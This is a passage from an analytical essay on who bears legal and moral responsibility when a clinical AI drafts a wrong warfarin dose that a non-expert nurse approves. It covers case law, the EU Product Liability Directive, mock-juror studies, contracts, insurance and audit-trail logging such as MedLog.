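Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives this clause as the reason the developer escaped liability. The clause did matter, because the court used the licence to divide the duties. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and keep its protocols accurate, while the doctors had to interpret the scans, diagnose and refer.

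But the judges also had other reasons. The widow had accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, but reading them was not its job. She had not alleged that the design was negligent, and had produced no evidence of wrong data or faulty protocols. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for using the programme on a man of 29, when it was meant for people in their fifties. Her complaints also concerned medical care, which Alabama governs under a statute that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise.

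The case therefore protects developers less than it first appears to. The court accepted that a mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it left room for a claim backed by evidence of such a mistake. The patient in the warfarin case could point to one, because the model recommended a specific dose that was wrong. The HeartWise fraud claim may also matter to a developer that advertises expert advice while its contract tells clinicians to check everything.

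Later rulings are scarce. In October 2025, the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had centered on AI. Nearly a year later, Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real cases as a reason to study invented ones.

### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will soon have a clearer claim against developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and imposes liability without fault, so a patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

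The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in its pre-signature text, confirms that products include cloud software and AI systems but excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes wasn't a defective product. A developer might argue that a warfarin recommendation is likewise only information. That argument seems weak, since the patient's complaint would be about the software that produced the advice, but no court has tested it under the new rules.

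#### What the patient must show

The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and its intended users' needs.

In the warfarin case, the claim against the developer depends largely on what information the model received. If the chart listed the antibiotic and the model failed to account for it, the defect is fairly easy to describe. If nobody had entered the antibiotic, the developer could say that the advice suited the information the model was given. The patient would reply that safe dosing software should prompt users about new medicines before it recommends anything.

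Patients seldom know how software works, so the Directive gives them some help. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which includes lacking a log that the law requires; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

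Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. A brain bleed is a typical result of too much warfarin. In very complex cases, where the patient would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it if he shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

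To obtain evidence, the claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, in a form the claimant can understand. It can also protect trade secrets. Under the preamble, the developer may have to compile documents that don't yet exist.

#### When the reviewer should have caught it

Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same when a defect and another person's mistake both contribute to the harm. If the man's losses came to €1 million, he could claim the full amount from the developer even if the nurse had also been negligent. The developer could then try to recover a share from the clinic under national law. A court can reduce the award only for the injured person's own fault, for example if he hid the antibiotic.

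This is much better for the patient than the argument that helped HeartWise, but the developer can still rely on the reviewer in one way. Article 13 applies only if the product is defective, and the developer could argue that it wasn't, because it was a drafting tool for professionals, nobody can expect every draft to be right, and it was safe enough when used with review.

The patient could draw two arguments from the preamble. The first is that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling clinicians to verify the dose would not be a complete defence. The second is that foreseeable use includes reasonable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Experiments have repeatedly found that reviewers miss errors, so their lapses are foreseeable too. These are good arguments, but a court could still decide that an occasional wrong draft is consistent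 with the safety people are entitled to expect.

#### Where the Directive doesn't help

The Directive doesn't cover the nurse's negligence or the clinic's failure to supervise her, which stay under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have dealt with other claims for harm caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. A clinic counts as a tool's manufacturer if it develops the tool itself, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's and puts it into service, but not if it only uses a tool it bought.

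A product already on the market remains under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies the product. Each country must also write the Directive into its own law, and an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December, five days before the deadline.

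The United Kingdom may also start treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission has proposed the change and is taking comments until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a clinician acted reasonably. Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but lawyers settle the others with a likely verdict in mind. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

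Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, wrote about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk of liability:

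| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the advice was non-standard, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. The gap for standard advice was fairly small, though. Among Americans, it was 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original study.

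The advice turned out to be bad when a doctor accepted it and harmed the patient, but when a doctor rejected it, following it might have prevented the harm. Participants may have been reacting to this missed chance as much as to the disagreement with AI.

The warfarin case most resembles the third row of the table, since the draft recommended something other than usual care and the nurse accepted it. The protection that row suggests may not extend to her, because the unusual dose in the experiment was a cancer doctor's considered choice, whereas an expert at her trial would explain that the draft did not account for a well-known interaction.

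In a study of more than 1,300 people, participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. So a clinic that measures how often its model is wrong may be able to help a clinician who reasonably overruled the model.

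Whether the reviewer examines the case before seeing the AI's output also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand. Jurors might likewise be less likely to fault a nurse who recorded her own plan before seeing the model's draft. However, the extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

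None of these studies involved a nurse, so it is unclear whether jurors would forgive her for relying on software with more medical knowledge than she had, or blame her for approving something she didn't understand. The results for doctors do suggest an awkward incentive to approve the model's advice, because a reviewer may look worse in court if she wrongly overrules it than if she wrongly agrees with it.

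### Contracts and insurance

The developer and the clinic can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. HeartWise's licence, for example, gave the clinic the final decision about patients. Software contracts often go further by disclaiming any promise that the output is accurate, requiring a professional to check it, or capping what the developer will pay. An indemnity clause may also make the clinic repay the developer if a patient sues.

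Suppose the rural clinic pays $500 a month for the model and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. If the clinic has to pay the man $800,000, it can recover at most $6,000 under the contract. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, but a small clinic probably has to accept the standard ones.

The patient never signed this contract, so it doesn't normally stop him from suing the developer. The EU Directive forbids any contractual limit on a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but it doesn't cover what the developer and the clinic owe each other. A European developer might pay the man in full and then claim the money back from the clinic under an indemnity, unless national contract law prevented it.

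Hospitals are trying to resist such terms. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. He says the health system is responsible at present. The American Medical Association is lobbying for developers to bear more of the loss, and Bettelheim reports that the association also wants the law to require developers to carry adequate insurance.

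Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, has already bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson thinks this may be an early sign of technology companies accepting a share of liability. How much the insurance helps patients depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. For example, a policy that covered only renewals a physician had reviewed would be of little use once physicians reviewed only a sample.

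Clinics should also read their own insurance policies. Medical Economics reports that some American insurers now add terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting cover to FDA-approved uses. European insurers may pay less, or impose conditions, if a clinic uses an unvalidated tool or uses a tool outside its intended purpose. A general chatbot giving warfarin doses could easily fail to meet such terms, and the clinic might discover this only after the man had sued.

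### The warfarin case with three reviewers

Suppose the man's INR is 8 when he reaches hospital, so the warfarin dose is a likely cause of the bleed. If it had been 2.6, he would struggle to prove causation against anyone, because some patients bleed even on the right dose. Whoever prescribed the antibiotic and the pharmacist who dispensed it may also be liable, but his claim over the draft depends on who approved it.

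If the nurse reviewed the advice, the patient's case against her rests on her failure to look up the antibiotic or call the doctor. She would have a better defence if the clinic had told her that the software checked for interactions. Causation is also harder to prove against her, because calling the doctor would have helped only if he had answered in time and corrected the dose. The patient's negligence claim against a reviewer may therefore be weakest when that reviewer was least able to protect him. His claim against the clinic for its own negligence is strongest here, because the clinic chose her for the task and gave her little support.

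A family doctor who regularly manages warfarin would be at greater risk of liability. A reasonable family doctor would probably check for an interaction between warfarin and this antibiotic, and this doctor could have changed the dose without calling anybody. His lawyers might point out that the primary care physicians in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts. That could support an argument that the clinic gave him too many drafts to read, but it wouldn't make missing this error reasonable. The clinic is vicariously liable for him if he is an employee, but if he is a contractor, the patient may have to claim from him and his insurer.

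The claim is simplest if a haematologist approved the draft. The court would compare her with other haematologists, who could not plausibly say they would have left the dose unchanged. The clinic could fairly argue that it chose an excellent reviewer, so the man would have little basis for criticising its own arrangements unless it had rushed her. In the United States, the developer could argue more convincingly than in the nurse's case that a learned intermediary had made the decision.

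Under the EU Directive, the man could claim the full amount from the developer of a defective product in all three cases, whatever the reviewer's expertise. That expertise might still affect whether the product was defective, because software sold to haematologists as a calculating aid can leave more to the user's judgment than software sold to rural clinics as a source of doses.

Most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, as Penn State notes. The clinic's insurer might pay the man without admitting fault, on condition that he keep the terms confidential. He would be compensated but might never learn why the nurse approved the dose, and the clinic might keep asking her to approve other doses.

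## How should responsibility be divided when reviewers differ in expertise?

A settlement would compensate the man, but the clinic could still ask the same nurse to approve the same kind of draft the next day. Current liability law mostly doesn't settle whether the clinic should do that, or who should be held responsible when she misses something. *AI liability*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a World Health Organization survey released in November 2025 found only four countries in the organization's European region with liability standards for AI errors.

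Insurers, philosophers and doctors' organisations have proposed answers. Most of them assumed the reviewer would be a doctor, so their arguments may not hold for someone who knows less.

### The person who signs

The simplest rule is that whoever signs off on the advice is responsible for everything that follows. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* gives the malpractice insurers' version, in which a practitioner who signs off on a wrong diagnosis is liable because nobody can sue a software program. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* agreed, reasoning that the doctor is supposed to oversee the system, so a doctor who just trusts it is at fault if the patient dies.

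There is a good argument for this rule. Many people shape a model's advice, and if each can blame another, the patient may find that nobody is accountable. Naming one responsible person prevents that. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, reject the rule but state the case for it fairly. On that case, the clinician in charge is supposed to collect advice from colleagues and computers, weigh it and find its mistakes, so if she misses one, she hasn't done her job.

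To review a model's advice, a clinician has to be able to find its mistakes. Smith and colleagues point out that hospitals buy these systems to do things their clinicians can't, and then expect those clinicians to notice when the systems fail. A clinician is at fault if she follows wrong advice or rejects right advice, even if she had no way to tell them apart.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes and received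 most of the public attention, although the automation had helped create the situation.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, applied a similar idea to medicine. A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, and a clinician can draw liability away from everyone who designed, bought and configured the software. They worry about more than money. Clinicians involved in a patient's injury sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and part of what helps them recover is learning how to prevent the next one. That is difficult if nobody can explain the software's error. (Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

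The signature rule suits a reviewer who could have done the work herself. A haematologist with enough time can reject the draft and write her own, so the rule's defenders can fairly say that nobody forced her to sign. The nurse can reject the draft too, but if the doctor doesn't answer, the man goes home without a dose. Smith and colleagues describe further pressures on a clinician, such as a national body that recommends the system and a hospital that has paid for it. The rule is therefore fair to the nurse only to the extent that she could check the draft or pass it on.

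### Responsibility that follows control and knowledge

A more flexible principle gives each person as much responsibility as their control and knowledge justify. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a version of it on 13 October 2026, in a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. As Aarathi Kallur and a co-author summarise it, the framework has four questions for health care providers:

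- What clinical function does the AI perform?
- What evidence shows that it can, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under whose oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

The answer to the last question depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework isn't binding.

Smith and colleagues reach a similar position by applying to developers the usual conditions for moral responsibility, voluntary action and reasonable foresight. Developers choose to sell clinical software, and they can foresee that some outputs will be wrong and that some clinicians will accept them. A warning to check everything shifts only part of the responsibility to the clinician, because developers also know that people check imperfectly.

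#### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made an argument that threatens this principle. He argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the factory, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it, and it would be unfair to blame either of them. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting harms for which nobody is responsible.

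Smith and colleagues give a good answer. They call the outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable" because a developer can't know which draft will be wrong but knows that some will be. The developer chose to release the product anyway. They also describe systems that learn from every use, whereas a language model in a clinic usually changes only when its developer updates it, so the developer has more control than Matthias's argument allows.

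#### A different gap for the non-expert

This principle is harder to apply to the nurse. She has the authority to reject the draft, but she has no control over the model and may not know that the antibiotic matters. She therefore bears little responsibility for the dose, which seems right. But the others have excuses too. The doctor never saw the draft. The clinic's manager has no medical training and relied on the developer's description. The developer never met the patient and supplied a tool whose output professionals were meant to check.

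The same thing can happen in court. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a negligence claim against a clinician can fail if she reasonably relied on a wrong output, and that the patient then has to consider suing the developer or supplier. Such a suit is difficult in Britain because the current law on defective products may not cover software.

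This gap differs from the one Matthias described, in which nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. In the warfarin case, a pharmacist could have recognised the error in seconds, but the clinic sent the draft to a nurse. The gap also has little to do with the opacity that concerns Smith and colleagues, because a perfectly transparent model could have made the same mistake and the nurse might still have missed it.

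The principle needs an addition for non-experts. If a reviewer is excused from responsibility because she lacked the knowledge, that responsibility must pass to whoever assigned her the review. Otherwise, a clinic could reduce the total responsibility its staff bear by choosing reviewers who know less. Smith and colleagues would still hold a clinician responsible for following a "glaringly dangerous" recommendation, but the danger here would be obvious to a haematologist and not to many nurses, so whoever chooses the reviewer also determines which dangers will be glaring.

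### The clinic that chose the reviewer

There are more reasons to hold the clinic responsible. It decided that the model could draft warfarin doses, which nurse would review them, how long she would have and whom she could phone, and it could change any of these decisions at any time. It also sees hundreds of drafts, so it can notice a pattern of errors that no single nurse would.

Small clinics might reasonably object that they can't do what this demands. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), notes that evaluating and monitoring AI one hospital at a time is expensive, so only some hospitals can do it. The Epic Sepsis Model, an earlier tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition in an external validation study, according to Cognizant's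 *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). It was widely used, and only the hospitals were responsible for overseeing it. A clinic with one doctor and no pharmacist could hardly have discovered the problem. If the law made such clinics answer for everything, some would stop using these tools, and their patients might be worse off.

This objection is a strong reason not to make the clinic test the model, since testing takes specialists and a lot of cases. Regulators could do the testing instead, or larger hospital groups could do it and share their results. But the objection is a weak reason not to hold the clinic responsible for its choice of reviewer. The clinic doesn't need specialists or test cases to know that its nurse has never adjusted warfarin and that its doctor is often out of reach. It can send warfarin questions straight to the doctor, or find a pharmacist elsewhere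 who will take the calls.

### The developer and its defects

The Medical Protection Society, a member-owned organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing claims, wants developers to bear more of the responsibility. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) proposes that British law treat AI systems as products and make developers, manufacturers and suppliers strictly liable for defects, as the new EU directive does. The Society argues that this would "align responsibility with control" and give developers a reason to make safer tools.

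One of its invented cases resembles the nurse's. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her family doctor's practice enters her blood results into an AI system, which wrongly recommends a higher dose. The doctor follows the advice, and a week later she needs surgery and intensive care for a gut bleed. Medical Protection concludes that the doctor keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription but that the developer should be liable too.

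The case supports shared liability, but less clearly than Medical Protection suggests. A stomach illness can raise the INR, and Medical Protection doesn't specify whether anyone told the software about the patient's illness. If nobody did, the developer can argue that the advice was sound given the information the software received. The reviewer was also a doctor who could have questioned the advice. The argument for holding the developer partly liable is stronger in the nurse's case, if the developer knew or should have known that people like her would be reviewing doses.

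Developers can object that strict liability makes them pay for errors that depend heavily on how a clinic uses the product. They might raise prices or refuse to supply small clinics. Suppose a developer serves 1,000 clinics at $6,000 a year each, and defective warfarin advice causes two bleeds a year that cost $800,000 each. Covering those losses would add $1,600 to each clinic's annual bill, or about 27%. A small clinic could survive that increase more easily than a single $800,000 claim. If the losses were ten times as large, the developer would have good reason to withdraw the product and perhaps should do so.

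Some people in the industry have made it harder to argue that the reviewer is the safeguard. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an article in the medical journal JAMA whose writers include the chief executive of Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla. They predict that AI alone will probably provide better cognitive care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. A developer who believes that can't credibly defend a lawsuit by arguing that a nurse who reviewed the advice should have caught the error.

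Lawton and colleagues would rather have the model predict what is likely to happen under each option than recommend a dose. The clinician and patient would then decide together. They think clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for a decision they understood. This would probably work well for a family doctor. The nurse would at least learn that the dose involves a trade-off, but she would still have to choose the dose herself.

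The British government has responded cautiously. A health department spokesperson quoted in Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors* promised to review the recommendations and said NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, was drafting guidance on AI liability. The Law Commission has since proposed treating software as a product, so Medical Protection may get much of what it wants.

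### Paying without finding fault

Under all these positions, the patient must show that somebody did something wrong or that a product was defective. A no-fault scheme drops that requirement. In New Zealand, a patient with a treatment injury applies to a public fund without having to prove negligence, and in return generally can't sue for compensation.

For AI, Smith and colleagues and Lawton and colleagues both mention a narrower idea, in which clinicians and developers pay into a shared insurance pool that covers harm from these systems. Neither works out the details. Such a pool would appeal to a patient because his compensation wouldn't depend on how much his reviewer knew or whether a lawyer wanted his case. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides on the website of an insurer for nurses, lists a patient's attractiveness to claimants' lawyers among the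 things that affect the risk of a claim. Lawyers may not find the case of a retired man of 72 very attractive, because he has no lost salary to claim.

One risk of a pooled fund is that developers and clinics could pay their premiums and carry on as before. The fund could charge more to those with worse records, but a rural clinic might then pay more because it has no pharmacist, even though its patients already get less care. The fund would also pay the man without providing accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires people to explain their conduct to a forum that can question them.

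In New Zealand, a no-fault fund compensates injured patients, and a separate Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints about care. This seems the best version of the no-fault position. Compensation can replace the lawsuit, but someone still has to find out why the clinic assigned the review of a warfarin dose to a nurse who couldn't judge it.

### What each group stands to gain

The AMA, which represents physicians, has been the most active group in this debate during 2026. Its liability framework, published in late October, gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the central argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays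 out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also targets contract clauses that make a customer cover the vendor's losses. The AMA presents the framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and decided to lobby for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy holds that when a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable, not the physician. Bettelheim adds that it would also make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product.

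The protection for declining advice is a sensible response to the finding that mock jurors judge doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But the November protections cover only physicians, although the October principle of control and knowledge would apply to anyone. A nurse who rejected the same draft would need legislators to extend the protections to her. The policy could also have an odd result in a small practice. If the rural clinic's doctor owns the clinic and requires the nurse to use the model, the policy would protect him as a physician even though he imposed the tool.

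Earlier in 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a separate framework on physicians' duties. TechTarget reports that one duty is to help define which tasks must stay with physicians rather than pass to other practitioners. Some tasks should stay with physicians, but dividing tasks by profession would give responsibility for a warfarin dose to an orthopaedic surgeon ahead of a nurse who runs a warfarin clinic.

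Other groups also want someone else to take on more of the responsibility. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, Bettelheim reports, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports a complaint from Medical Protection that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility by contract. In its slides, NSO urges buyers to bargain for indemnity and for a properly insured developer, but a nurse doesn't negotiate her employer's software contracts and has probably never seen the terms she depends on.

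Patients want to avoid injury and, if it happens, to receive compensation and an explanation. They also tend to trust human review. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a person conducted the final review. This gives a clinic a reason to advertise that a nurse checks every draft, and patients would probably assume that she is able to check them properly.

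### Would a lighter burden make reviewers careless?

If the nurse won't have to answer for the dose, she may approve it without checking it. This worry is reasonable, since the physicians in Zhang's pilot felt responsible for every line and checked them all.

However, formal responsibility doesn't guarantee careful review. Clinical officers in the Penda trial kept full responsibility for their patients, yet the expert panel thought they handled most red alerts wrongly. In Penda's earlier study, coaching and personal feedback led officers to resolve more of these alerts. Neither study varied the officers' liability, so they can't show what effect changing it would have had. But they suggest that clinics have better ways to improve reviewing than the threat of a lawsuit.

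The threat of liability may well make a reviewer more careful about things she can check, such as the patient's current medicines, but it doesn't give her the knowledge of sulfamethoxazole she needs to judge the dose. She can only refuse every warfarin draft or approve it and hope it is right. Smith and colleagues and Lawton and colleagues both expect that many clinicians who face liability for things they can't judge will stop using the system. That might be a good result if the non-expert can phone a doctor, but where there is no doctor, the patient could lose some useful advice.

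The worry is greater under the AMA's proposals, because they would protect physicians whether they followed or declined the advice. Bettelheim reports that the physician must have used the tool as intended, so much depends on what the intended use includes. If it includes comparing the draft with the patient's medicines, a physician who skipped that step would lose the protection. If it only means reading the draft and approving it, the protection would cover careless reviewers too. A developer who writes the instructions would therefore decide how much care the law expects, and would have an interest in demanding a great deal.

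Smith and colleagues argue that a developer who can pass every loss to clinicians has little reason to make its system safer than buyers require. Moving some liability from the nurse to the developer might make the nurse slightly less careful and the developer more careful. This is probably worthwhile when the developer can fix an error in every clinic at once and the nurse would have missed it anyway.

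### Dividing responsibility by task

Each of these positions is right about part of the work, which suggests dividing responsibility by task. An article in Becker's Hospital Review proposes such a division, in which developers would answer for design, data, performance claims and known limits. Health systems would answer for choosing, testing and integrating the tool and for training staff. Clinicians would answer for using it appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and recording why they relied on it or overrode it.

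The clinicians' part works badly for a non-expert. Checking in proportion to risk asks the most of her where a mistake would be worst, whether or not she is able to check. For her, higher risk should mean passing the case on sooner. The choice of reviewer also needs its own line, since so much depends on it:

| Task | Who answers for it | The warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model's advice reasonably safe for its intended users | Developer | The model ignored an antibiotic in the chart, or never asked about new medicines |
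| Deciding what the model may draft | Clinic | It allowed the model to recommend warfarin doses |
| Choosing the reviewer and giving her time, training and backup | Whoever assigned the review, usually the clinic | It chose a nurse who doesn't adjust warfarin and named nobody to replace the doctor |
| Checks within the reviewer's competence | Reviewer | She should ask the man what he has started taking and compare it with the draft |
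| Passing the case on | Reviewer, if she had a reason to and a way to do it; otherwise the clinic | She should call about the antibiotic, and somebody should answer |
| Judging the dose | A person qualified to judge it; if the clinic assigned nobody, the clinic | Nobody did this |

The last row is the most important. The signature rule fills it with the nurse's name, while dividing responsibility by task leaves it visibly empty and makes the clinic accountable for the gap.

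Small changes in the facts change how responsibility is divided. If the clinic had trained the nurse to call about every new medicine and she didn't bother, she is responsible for a serious lapse, even though she couldn't have worked out the dose. If she called twice, got no reply and approved the draft so that the man would have something to take that evening, most of the responsibility shifts to the clinic. If the developer had advertised that the software checked for interactions, some of her responsibility shifts to the developer. If the reviewer had been a haematologist, she would fill the last row herself.

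A patient shouldn't have to read through six rows to find out whom to ask. With the single signature, he had one name. A clinic can keep that advantage by appointing someone, preferably not the nurse, to explain what happened and arrange a remedy. That person would speak for the clinic without taking the blame for everyone's part.

The limits of the nurse's competence would remain in dispute, including whether that competence includes thinking to look up an interaction. People may also disagree about how much the clinic's poverty excuses. A clinic that couldn't recruit a pharmacist had less choice than one that wouldn't pay for one, although the man's injury is the same in both cases.

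Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%, unlike shares of damages. The man recovers his losses only once, so each dollar the developer pays is one the clinic doesn't. But showing that the clinic set the nurse up to fail reduces her blame only if the clinic made the right action harder or less obvious to her. If she knew the antibiotic was dangerous and approved the draft anyway, she could be fully to blame, and so could the manager who ignored her earlier complaints about the doctor's phone.

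## What should an audit trail record, and what can it reveal later?

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what the model received, what it produced, and what the reviewer saw and did. The clinic needs a record from the time because, once the man has bled, people may remember differently whether the nurse knew the antibiotic was dangerous and whether her manager had ignored complaints about the doctor's phone.

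Electronic health records already log who opened a chart and when. But Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that these logs don't capture the use of AI models, and that no widely adopted standard does.

### The record for the warfarin dose

If the clinic had kept a full trail, the man's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
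|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and the clinic's standing instructions to it | Which other patients received advice from the same set-up |
| Request and patient data | 10:12. "What should we do about his warfarin?" Age 72, atrial fibrillation, warfarin 5 mg, last INR 2.4, sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim since yesterday | The model had the antibiotic, so the developer can't blame missing data |
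| Sources retrieved | A guideline passage on how often to test stable patients | The search found nothing on interactions |
| Output | "Continue 5 mg. Repeat INR in four weeks." | The exact advice |
| Screen | The draft and an "approve" button, with the medicines list on another tab | How easily the nurse could compare the two |
| Reviewer | Her name; registered nurse; no training in warfarin dosing | The clinic gave the review to someone who couldn't judge the dose |
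| Time | Opened 10:13:05, approved 10:13:46 | The draft was open for 41 seconds |
| Edits | None | The patient received the model's advice unchanged |
| Reason | "INR stable" | The ground she gave, which leaves out the antibiotic |
| Escalation | None recorded | Nobody passed the case on through the software |
| Outcome | Day 6: brain bleed, INR 8 | The harm and its timing |

A difference in one entry, such as the antibiotic or the nurse's training, can shift much of the responsibility from one person to another. Clinics could easily leave out the reviewer's competence, because a record with her name and licence number looks complete without it. They also need to record what her competence was on the day of the review, since she may take a course on warfarin the following month.

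The audit trail needs the model's exact output because the model may answer the same question differently next time. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions about patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. When the software repeated a question about the same patient, the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But when the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients. If a nurse followed a wrong dose in a model's draft, an investigator who entered her question a year later could get the right dose and wrongly conclude that she had misread the draft.

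The clinic should also keep drafts the nurse discarded or replaced. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed real hospital admissions to several AI systems, giving each system only the information available at each point in the patient's stay. At one Chinese hospital, physicians judged that 55.2% of the runs ending in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A log of only the final answers would have omitted those decisions.

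### MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose a common format called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields:

1. A header with the time and identifying numbers
2. The model and its version
3. The user, which can be a person or another program
4. The target, usually a patient
5. The inputs
6. Internal artifacts, such as retrieved passages and reasoning steps
7. The outputs that people see
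8. Outcomes
9. Feedback from users

The software writes the record in stages, so it can add an outcome weeks later. A failed request still leaves a record.

Tests of MedLog in four places show that a log can reveal problems nobody at the bedside could see. An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, used a model that warned of organ failure. The model's average risk score for circulatory failure fell from 0.18 when the patient's last blood test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. A doctor would have seen a reassuringly low score, but the problem was that the data were old.

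A model monitored patients with tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City. For one patient, a clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of a recognised change to severe disease. Without the log, those alerts would probably have counted as false alarms.

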